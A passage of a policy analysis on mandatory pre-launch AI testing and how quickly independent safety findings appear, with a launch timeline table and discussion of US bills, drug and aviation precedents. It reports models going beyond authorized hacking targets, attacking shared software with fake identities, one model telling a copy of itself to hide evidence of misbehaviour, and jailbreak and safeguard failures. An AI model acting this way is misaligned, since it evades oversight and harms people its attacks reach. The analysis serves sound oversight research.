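In the EU, a company that has signed the code would have to justify giving testers ten business days instead of 20. If it followed the 20-day example, testing would run until March 26 and the earliest launch on a working day would be March 29. But it could launch on March 15 without seeking permission and defend its choice if the AI Office investigated. The EU therefore has a flexible testing standard rather than a strict waiting period, though the standard could work like one if the office penalized companies for giving testers too little time.

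In China, the developer could not open a public chatbot until regulators completed the filing, however long that took. This approval requirement mainly concerns content. The developer could probably still publish the weights on March 15.

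## How long independent findings take to appear

All of these laws tie duties to a model's launch, but independent findings about its safety appear over a much longer period. Claims of a jailbreak or another safeguard failure can appear within days. Structured evaluations, in which specialists run a planned set of tests, appear anywhere from shortly before launch to several weeks after it, though one took eight months. The typical academic study covers much older models.

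### GPT-6.2 Astra: what the developer knew and when the public heard

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually complete timeline for one outside test. SecureBio got access on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30 and delivered its final report on November 13. It published its results on December 2.

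In one test, SecureBio asked the model to help evade the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI's biology classifiers were switched off to see whether the model would refuse by itself. Earlier pre-release models had refused every time, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests. Sometimes it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, and SecureBio warned that such help could still be useful with a harmful sequence. After the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with full safeguards had blocked these requests throughout.

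OpenAI therefore knew about the weakness 18 days before launch, and SecureBio published its account 15 days after launch. A developer may already know about a problem even when independent findings appear long after launch. The delay probably did little damage here because OpenAI had already fixed the fault. It would have mattered more if OpenAI had launched the model without a fix.

UK AISI published its results a day before SecureBio. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models completed the attack with their hacking safeguards off. UK AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper came out 14 days after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, 89 days after GPT-6 Astra and 145 days after Sol. A harder test can produce new findings about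 old models, so a long delay doesn't necessarily mean the testers worked slowly.

Commentary on the developer's documents appears sooner than independent test results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed OpenAI's system card four days after launch. Such a review can catch weak reasoning, but it doesn't close the gap between launch and independent testing because it relies on the developer's results.

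### Thirteen launches compared

The table shows days from launch or, for DeepSeek and GLM models, from the publication of the weights. It includes outside results that first appeared in a developer's documents. A dash means only that the date is unknown; findings may still exist, published or not.

Three of the newer rows need explanation. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) dates that model's general release to November 10, although Google had announced it on October 28. The date for GPT-6 Astra is the day OpenAI published the system card, when only selected organizations had the model. The safeguard result for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026).

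| Model or feature | Launch | First public jailbreak or safeguard failure | First structured outside evaluation | First public evidence of real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | Day 11 (Cisco and University of Pennsylvania) | Day 253 (CAISI) | — |
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | — | — | By day 3 (users) |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Day 0 (OpenAI's hired biologists) | Day 0 (METR and others) | — |
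| Grok image editing | December 25–29, 2025 | Almost at once (users) | Day 2–6 (Copyleaks) | Almost at once (users) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | — | Day 35 (METR's review of Anthropic's risk report) | Day 216 (Anthropic, about a break-in before launch) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late April 2026 | About day 15–21 (FAR.AI) | About day 5–11 (CAISI) | — |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | Day 3 (Amazon) | Day 0 (UK AISI) | — |
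| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | By day 0 (UK AISI) | 13 days before launch (METR) | Day 12 (OpenAI, about copies used in testing) |
| GLM-5.3 | About August 28, 2026 | About day 30 (Anthropic) | About day 20 (CAISI) | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | — | Day 0 (UK AISI and Apollo) | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | — | By day 8 (METR) | — |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10, 2026 | — | — | — |
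| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | Day 15 (SecureBio; fixed before launch) | Day 14 (UK AISI) | — |

The first evaluation of a model often doesn't cover what a particular reader needs to know. CAISI's quick report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered the model's abilities and cost. FAR.AI tested the safeguards and published ten days later. Low-skill attackers got past them in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked without changes.

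GPT-6 Astra had outside results on launch day, but more worrying ones followed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that, in a new test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, the model went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. UK AISI published its own simulations 25 days after the card. The model attacked shared software in 29.2% of them, sometimes using fake identities, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). The two results come from different tests and don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the 0% might have expected the model to stay within its limits more generally.

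Even a finding published before launch may not prevent harm. METR reported on June 26 that the incidents OpenAI had shared with it included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents. Fifteen days after the report, copies of Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which is a reason to doubt that OpenAI's monitoring was as thorough as those detections suggested.

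### Late safety documents

Developers also publish some of their own safety evidence after launch, which can delay independent findings. Anthropic published its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 five days late, and METR could publish its review only after that.

A staged release can make it hard to say whether a document is late, because a limited preview is not a launch. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). Google's safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed on October 13. The full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) is also from October and includes sections on independent testing for hacking, manipulation, and chemical and biological risks. The partners had the model before either document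 came out.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues made a wider comparison in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025). They examined 186 developer reports issued at model release and 248 sources published afterward, covering social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. In 37 of the later sources (15%), developers reported results about their own models, so the release reports did not contain all of the developers' own evidence.

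Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with METR, Apollo and UK AISI because these cover risks other than social impact. Their figures therefore can't show how often developers publish hacking or biology results late. Their interviews suggest that one reason documents are missing is that developers give social impact reporting low priority unless it helps people adopt the product or a rule requires it.

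### Academic studies lag much further behind

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how far the models in academic papers are from the best available. The researchers searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, for work from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 papers tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. An AI model extracted the details, mostly from titles and abstracts.

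For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor calculated

gap = score of the best public model at the time of the test − score of the best model in the paper

The scores come from an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers with usable scores. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

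The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers that state the date may also be more careful in other ways, so this group may not be typical.

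The search also missed many papers that neither name a model nor mention language models in the title or abstract. An audit of two related subject areas suggested that it found about 60% of the eligible work. The result is also a difference in ability, which can't be converted directly into days.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examines 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, covering January 2023 to June 2026. For the 5,775 records where a lag could be calculated, it counts the quarters from the release of the newest model named to the study's publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026, or from about four months to eighteen.

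Some increase in the mean lag was inevitable, because a model that is no longer updated keeps aging. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of models as in 2023, the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters. The switch to newer models offset about 56% of the expected increase.

The median randomized trial, usually the strongest kind of medical evidence, tested a model that was 21 months old, while the median preprint, which comes out before peer review, tested one that was three months old. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of model, since 62% of the trials used a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of model families still in development, trials lagged no more than other work.

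Their data don't rule out slow research as a cause. A trial that started with a current model would count as a study of a discontinued family if the developer stopped updating the model before the results came out. The method can also hide delays in studies of current families. If a paper named GPT-4, the researchers assumed it had used the newest version available at publication, even if the work had started with an older one. The comparison also included only 22 trials.

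The medical study covers only PubMed and finds model names only in titles and abstracts. Its lag figures include 69% of randomized trials but 36% of preprints, so the difference in lag between the two is approximate.

### What carries over to safety research

Both studies mostly cover what models can do, and neither measures how long it takes to find a safety problem. A paper about a two-year-old model could be the hundredth on the subject, and the first could have appeared within weeks of launch. Safety research can be quick when researchers can automate an attack and post the results as a preprint. It is likely to be slower when they need human volunteers, as in studies of emotional dependence.

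In the medical study, only 0.71% of the records on safety guardrails used a randomized, controlled or prospective design, compared with 2.5% of all records. Strong evidence about safeguards may therefore be missing altogether, even years after a model's launch.

Poor reporting is probably an even bigger problem for safety research than for capability research. Of the papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 21.2% stated whether the reasoning mode was on. A safety paper that left out the safeguard settings would be very hard to interpret. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers off refused 2.1% of the requests about DNA screening, while versions with full safeguards refused all of them.

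Weaknesses found in an older model may be more likely than strengths to carry over to a new one. DeepSeek V4 Pro still had its predecessor's weakness, but the first test version of GPT-6.2 Astra lacked a strength that earlier OpenAI models had. These are only two cases, but they suggest that testers should try old jailbreaks first and shouldn't assume that old safeguards still work.

### Why the measured delays can mislead

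The average delay looks too short if it leaves out models that have no independent findings yet. Suppose outsiders publish findings on three models after 0, 7 and 14 days, while two others have gone 25 and 60 days without any. The average for the first three is 7 days, but the average for all five will be at least 21 days. If no independent safety finding on Gemini 4 Carbon exists yet, the average should include the time since its launch as a minimum delay.

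Through private tests, developers and testers can learn of a problem well before the public does. A tester that finds no problems may never publish, and a developer may have the right to block a report. Readers can't tell from the published record how common either case is.

Minor findings can make the delay look shorter than it was for important ones. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), for example, automated attacks covered 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel confirmed 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, 1,282 from Fable 5.1 and 1,315 from Opus 4.8. These answers are safeguard failures, but not evidence of a universal jailbreak. A table of the first serious failures would need an agreed severity scale, and its dates could be much later than those of the first findings of any kind.

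Success rates can also depend on how often a model answers at all. In an attack that automatically searches for prompts that work, Fable 5 answered 56.1% of attempts and Opus 4.8 answered 91.0%. The attack succeeded in almost the same share of answered attempts, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The models differed more in how well they resisted persuasion.

Researchers also study some models far more than others. Four model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama) account for 86.7% of the papers in *Frontier Lag* whose main model could be identified. Testers may therefore find problems sooner, and find more of them, in a well-known model because more people are looking. An obscure model with no reported problems may have had few testers.

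Real harm is harder to date than the other events, because victims and investigators often can't tell which model was involved. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a CrowdStrike report that attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations in 2025. The table omits these attacks because the figure isn't broken down by model. A dash in the last column is therefore weak evidence that the model did no harm.

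### Differences by harm, release and finder

How long findings take to appear seems to depend most on the kind of harm. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's sexualized images within days, but the first of the lawsuits over slowly developing harm came 470 days after GPT-4o's original launch. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that fixed tests of content before release can't detect such harm even in principle. That may be too strong for tests that simulate long conversations, but even those can't show how a real person changes over several months.

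In hacking and biology, specialists usually found dangerous abilities or weak safeguards in AI models before anyone could show that a criminal had exploited them. A regulator would want the findings to come first, but this makes it hard to know how much harm they prevented.

The timing also depends on the kind of release. For closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, outside testers often had results ready by launch day because they had tested the models in advance. Structured evaluations of the open-weight models in the table appeared about 5 to 253 days after release, and the more recent ones came sooner. The GPT-4o update and Grok's image editing had no known outside safety evaluation before public release. Their problems were found quickly because they were easy to see, but a less obvious fault in an update could go unnoticed for much longer.

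Users found visible faults fastest, but they could rarely measure how common those faults were. Hired and invited testers could, though the public sometimes had to wait for their results. Competitors and customers also found problems, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3 and Amazon did with Fable 5. Their commercial interests are a reason to check their claims, but they have the staff and money to test thoroughly.

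The longest delay for a harmful act by a model itself was 216 days, for a break-in by Claude Opus 4.6. Few outsiders could have found the break-in sooner, because only the developer and its testing partner had the records.

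## Should a waiting period be mandatory?

A law could make developers wait so that more test findings arrive before a model is released. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all called for outside testing before launch, and members of Congress wrote several bills on the subject. They disagree about how long testing should last and what should happen if a model does badly.

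### Waiting for a date or for a decision

Suppose a developer gives a model to testers on March 1. Under a 30-day waiting period, the developer can launch the model on March 31, even if the tests went badly. Under an approval requirement, the developer can launch it as soon as it passes, even if that's March 10, but not before.

An approval requirement needs a standard for passing, and nobody has agreed on one. Even the EU's rules leave companies to decide what level of risk is acceptable, as Just Security points out. A waiting period can start without such a standard, but it only helps if the developer, or someone with power over the developer, acts on what the testers find.

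Companies planning a large merger in the United States usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days before completing it. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more documents, but they have to go to court to block the deal.

### The main proposals

| Proposal | Time before launch | Could anyone stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, first stage | Up to 30 days, voluntary | No |
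| Hassabis, later stage | Until the model passes | Yes, a standards body |
| Anthropic | Compulsory tests first | Yes, a federal agency |
| OpenAI | Until the tests finish or a deadline passes | No |
| Senator Mark Warner's bill | At least 45 days, compulsory | Unclear |
| Draft by Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Undecided | Yes, but the developer could go to court |

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. Reviews would be voluntary at first. Once the body's tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

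For the first stage of the plan, Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days" before release, which is a maximum, as in Executive Order 14409. Fortune (2026) described the plan as asking for models at least 30 days before release, which would be a minimum. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing.

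Anthropic (2026) went further in its June framework, proposing that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with the authority to act on them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios published the article on June 10, two days before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

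OpenAI's framework would require a CAISI evaluation but would not let CAISI block a launch. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could launch anyway, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted in its comments on the plan. The plan therefore caps the developer's wait but doesn't guarantee testers the minimum time that a waiting period would. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wants an international forum that certifies countries and companies, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

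Groups outside the industry have also asked for binding rules. Third Way, a center-left policy group in Washington, has proposed compulsory vetting. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others in asking Senate leaders for compulsory, independent evaluations (ARI, 2026). They wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could add to. FAR.AI, which also signed the request, is paid to test models and would probably gain work from such a law.

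### The Senate bill blocked on September 29

On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, sought unanimous consent in the Senate for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. A single objection defeats such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

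The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report safety or security incidents, or 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. These terms come from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Published accounts don't say whether the board could stop a launch, so the 45 days might be a waiting period or the first step of an approval process.

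Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal rules to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and argued that Congress should not legislate in haste during a race with China. Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing.

Cruz was working on another draft with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws and that the negotiators were fighting over who would run the tests. The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026,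 *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Other bills differ mainly in who does the testing. A 2025 bill by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test the most powerful systems before they are released, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and sets fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that both senators were pressing for a vote in September 2026. Warner had announced a separate bill in July, the Secure AI Development Act, which Senator Warner's office (2026) described as creating a "mandatory secure testing environment"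 for the most advanced models before deployment.

The FRONTIER Act, published by Representative Trahan's office (2026), relies on licensed private auditors instead. They would review a large developer's safety framework and how the developer governs and monitors risk. ARI objected that the bill lets developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. It also objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, even though the market for auditors would take years to develop.

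Another bill would force developers to hand over a model's weights and the software needed to run it, but would not make them wait until the National Security Agency had finished testing, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Compulsory access without a wait would have helped UK AISI when it couldn't get Claude Mythos 5.1, but not when it lacked the time to check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

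### The case for a compulsory wait

Testers often run out of time. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which left little room to repeat a failed test, and Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model. A mandatory waiting period would guarantee testers time that they now have to negotiate for. But nobody has measured how much extra days would improve testing, and they would do little to answer questions that require deeper access to a model.

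Competition also pushes companies to launch early. If one company waits a month and its rival doesn't, the rival may take its customers, so both have a reason to hurry even if they would prefer to wait. Hassabis thinks the field can solve the technical problems only if it gives itself "the time and space". Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who cosponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies heading for huge stock market listings would voluntarily put safety first.

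Companies sometimes hold models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But they can change their minds, and ARI argues that developers have backslid on their safety commitments over the past year. A minimum waiting period for all companies would remove the commercial disadvantage of waiting, but it would not stop them from racing to train stronger models and use them internally.

A waiting period could also help defenders. According to Lawfare, developers understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that have to defend against misuse can prepare, and this gap is widening. Small businesses, nonprofits and local governments are especially likely to be unprepared.

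If only the developer and a government laboratory have the model during the wait, these organizations gain nothing unless someone gives them its findings or finished patches. Even then, 30 days may be too short. In the formal models of release timing, defenders who needed several months to deploy protection gained little from a one-month head start. A mandatory wait would therefore work best alongside a program like Project Glasswing.

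The last argument for a mandatory waiting period is fairness. In 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, but it left Grok 4.5 on the market, although FAR.AI found Grok 4.5's safeguards much weaker than Fable 5's. If one rule applied to every frontier developer, companies could plan for it more easily, and officials would find it harder to use against a company they disliked.

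Giving every model the same waiting period can still be unfair, since a minor update needs less testing than a model that sets new records in hacking. Someone also has to decide which models the rule covers. If officials can change the threshold for coverage in secret, as they can under Executive Order 14409, companies may still suspect favoritism.

### The case against, and what can be said in reply

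A waiting period delays a new model's benefits to programmers, scientists and security teams as well as its risks. But a fixed delay shifts the schedule only once and doesn't have to slow progress. If a developer launches a model every two months and the law delays each one by 30 days, users get every model 30 days late but still get a new one every two months. This holds only if the developer can train the next model while the current one waits.

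The new model may also be safer than the one it replaces. In Anthropic's simulations, Claude Mythos 5.1 was much less willing than Mythos 5 to take severely harmful actions. If a law had delayed Mythos 5.1, customers would have kept using Mythos 5 in the meantime. A sensible rule would let developers release safety fixes immediately.

Foreign developers and publishers of open weights might not wait. Hassabis wants the same rules to apply to open and closed models from any country. A government can enforce such rules against companies that sell to its residents, but it can't stop people from downloading weights from abroad. A 30-day wait would use up part of the best closed models' lead over open-weight ones, and a 90-day wait could use up all their lead in general ability.

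There may also be too few testers. A team that spent 20 business days on each model could test about 12 a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models on September 22, 2026 alone. If testers fall behind, a model subject to a waiting period launches without proper tests, while one that needs approval is delayed. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly said that the effectiveness of OpenAI's plan depends on how many models CAISI can test before the deadline.

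Money could solve part of this problem. Hassabis suggests that industry pay most of the cost, enough to attract leading experts and run large tests. An industry-funded body might go easy on the companies that pay for it, but a compulsory fee would be safer than a contract that a developer could cancel after a bad report. Training testers would still take time, and a law that took effect before they were ready would produce rushed tests or long queues.

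Even with enough testers, a waiting period doesn't guarantee good tests. A developer could start the period by handing over an early checkpoint and then spend 30 days changing the model. It could also give testers only a version with all its safeguards on. To prevent this, the law would have to specify what access testers get and which changes restart the period. A retrained classifier might require a few days of new safeguard tests, while a large increase in ability might require the full period again. These details would complicate the rule, but without them a developer could comply with almost no useful testing.

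A mandatory waiting period might benefit large companies. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. This could lead to regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit.

Most startups would be exempt if the law covered only frontier models, as Hassabis proposes. A month's wait would be harder on a small company that did build a frontier model than on Google, which has other income. The risk of capture would remain, because under Hassabis's plan the body would at first develop its tests in consultation with the companies whose models it would test.

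Officials could also abuse their power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that letting officials decide when a model is safe enough will probably lead to regulatory capture, political interference and legal uncertainty. It adds that the current American process shares most of these faults, because outsiders don't know what makes a model too dangerous or safe enough to release. The Fable 5 dispute supports this criticism, since a source suggested that the model's return might depend on Anthropic's attitude.

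This objection is much stronger against an approval requirement than against a fixed wait, because an official who can't extend the 30 days has little to bargain with. The lack of a testing law also didn't protect Anthropic and OpenAI from government pressure. A published standard and a quick appeal to a court would limit abuse of an approval power, but a company that wins in court after six months has already lost most of the value of its launch.

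### Why a longer wait rarely finds a rare failure

Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 10 million conversations, perhaps by encouraging a user's delusion that most other models would question. Testers hold 100,000 conversations that resemble ordinary use. If *p* is the chance of failure in one conversation and *n* is the number of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

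1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 1/10,000,000 and *n* = 100,000, the result is about 1%. Doubling the amount of testing raises it to about 2%.

| Test conversations | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 200,000 | 2% |
| 1 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 95% |

After launch, the public holds 100 million conversations a day, which produce about ten failures. The first would probably occur within hours, although people might not recognize it. If testers held 100,000 conversations a week, they would need almost six years to reach 30 million, so a waiting period of 30 or 90 days would make little difference.

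Testers are more likely to find a failure if they know what to look for. Suppose the failure happens once in 10,000 conversations with people who already hold a delusional belief. If testers suspect that it mostly affects this group and devote all 100,000 conversations to it, they should see about ten failures. Software that simulates users can also hold millions of conversations quickly, but it may not behave like the people who trigger the failure. The calculation is therefore most discouraging for failures nobody has imagined.

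Dangerous capabilities are different because testers can ask for them directly. When UK AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview on an attack against a simulated company network, the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. This capability matters even though almost no ordinary user would ask for such an attack, because a criminal would ask for it and keep trying.

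A few weeks of testing can be enough to show that a model can hack a network, though building a realistic test takes longer than running it. Testing for that long provides little reassurance that the model won't cause harm through rare failures in ordinary use. Lawmakers who want to prevent harm from such failures should put more effort into monitoring after launch.

### What drug approval can teach

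Drug law in the United States began with something close to a waiting period. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1962, Congress ended automatic clearance and required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

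A sixty-day wait alone would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the link to birth defects became widely known only in late 1961. Kelsey kept it off by using her power to refuse inadequate evidence. This favors letting testers extend the wait if a developer doesn't answer their questions.

Delay can also do harm. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for deadlines, and reviews became much faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimates that the faster access saved the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. By these estimates, the faster reviews did more good than harm.

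Deadlines may have made some reviews worse, however. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, regulators make worse decisions under time pressure, which is a concern for OpenAI's proposal to let a developer launch if CAISI ran out of time.

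The life-year figures don't apply to AI models. Patients who have no other treatment can die if a cancer drug is delayed by a month, but most people waiting a month for a chatbot can use the previous version. A strong biology or security model might be an exception. A drug also mainly endangers the people who take it, while someone can use a model to attack people who have never used it.

The FDA also has evidence from controlled trials, which AI testers lack. Drug companies give a fixed chemical to people with a particular illness and compare them with patients who don't take it. A general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer keeps changing it. Drug trials still miss rare harms. A trial with 3,000 participants has only about a 26% chance of including anyone with a side effect that occurs in one person in 10,000. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval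 and can require new warnings or seek a drug's withdrawal.

### What aviation can teach

Amodei's proposal is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify the design of a new airliner before airlines can fly passengers in it. Under US guidance, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly test aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail, add backups and calculate the chance that a part and its backups all fail together.

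Calculating an aircraft's safety from the failure rates of its parts gets around the problem of rare failures, but it requires engineers to understand how the parts work and whether they fail independently. Developers can't yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. Two safeguards may also fail together, because the same unusual wording can get past both the model and its classifier. An AI regulator could therefore have the FAA's authority and still be unable to make the same kind of safety calculation.

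The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a long review can miss a serious flaw. The FAA took about five years to certify the aircraft, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 then killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software pushed the plane's nose down in response to faulty sensor readings. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, and important officials didn't know how powerful Boeing had made the software during development.

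FAA reviewers who were studying an outdated account of the software needed someone to tell them it had changed, or a way to find out themselves. More days would not have helped them. AI testers face the same problem when they get an early checkpoint or rely on a developer's description of its own model.

Aviation's safety system is strongest after an accident. Independent investigators examine what went wrong, publish their findings and recommend changes that also apply to other airlines. US authorities also grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. AI has no equivalent investigator with a legal right to the records. When METR examined the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided which dates METR could study.

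### Other ways to reduce the risk

#### Staged release

A staged release can find rare failures that testing before launch would miss. Suppose the developer in the earlier calculation first gives the model to a random 1% of its users, who hold 1 million conversations a day. Over 30 days, their 30 million conversations would produce about three failures on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. A full launch would produce about 300 in the same period.

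However, the developer has to notice those three failures, and people drifting into a delusion may not report it. A random 1% would also include some criminals. A developer worried about hacking should start with vetted defenders instead, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but security experts are a poor sample for finding emotional dependence. A model with both kinds of risk may need two stages.

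#### Monitoring and recall

Monitoring models after release, with the power to recall them, lets the public use them sooner than a waiting period would and limits the damage if something goes wrong. OpenAI's rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how quickly a recall can work, and the Fable 5 dispute shows the need for agreed rules. A law could require developers to keep usage records, let an independent body inspect them, and publish the conditions for withdrawing and restoring a model.

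A recall cannot undo great harm that a model has already helped someone do, and open weights cannot be recalled at all. The case for a mandatory wait is therefore stronger before a developer publishes weights than before it opens a service it can shut down. Executive Order 14409's unpublished framework does nearly the opposite by exempting open-weight models.

#### Liability

Under liability rules, developers choose when to launch but must pay for harm their models cause. In October 2026, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate framework for catastrophic risks. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, so liability could encourage them to delay only the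 models that seem risky.

But courts are slow and it is hard to prove what caused a harm, as the lawsuits against OpenAI show. A large enough disaster could also cost more than the company is worth, so the threat of damages would not fully reflect the risk. Insurance would help if insurers charged careless developers more. Fortune (2026) published an argument that insurers now lack trusted outside evidence to judge catastrophic risks, which independent evaluation could supply. Liability would then work better alongside compulsory testing than as a replacement for it.

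#### Delays that depend on capability

A law could also base the length of the delay on what a model can do. For example, a minor update might need no wait, a model that set new records for dangerous abilities might need 20 business days, and a large jump in abilities or an open-weight release might need more. This would reserve testers' time for the models most likely to cause serious harm and avoid delaying a small bug fix for a month.

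Deciding which group a model belongs to is the hard part. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill classifies models by the amount of computing used to train them, which is easy to measure but could miss a dangerous model that a developer had trained efficiently. The bill that King & Spalding describes classifies models by capability and covers those that someone could modify to become dangerous. Capability is closer to the risk, but measuring it requires testing the model before anyone knows how long the tests should take.

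A developer could do the first tests itself, under penalties for hiding results, and a regulator could check a sample of those tests. The law would also have to prevent a developer from dividing one large advance into several minor updates. It could require each version to be compared with the last one that outsiders fully tested, even if several updates came in between.

### What the public wants

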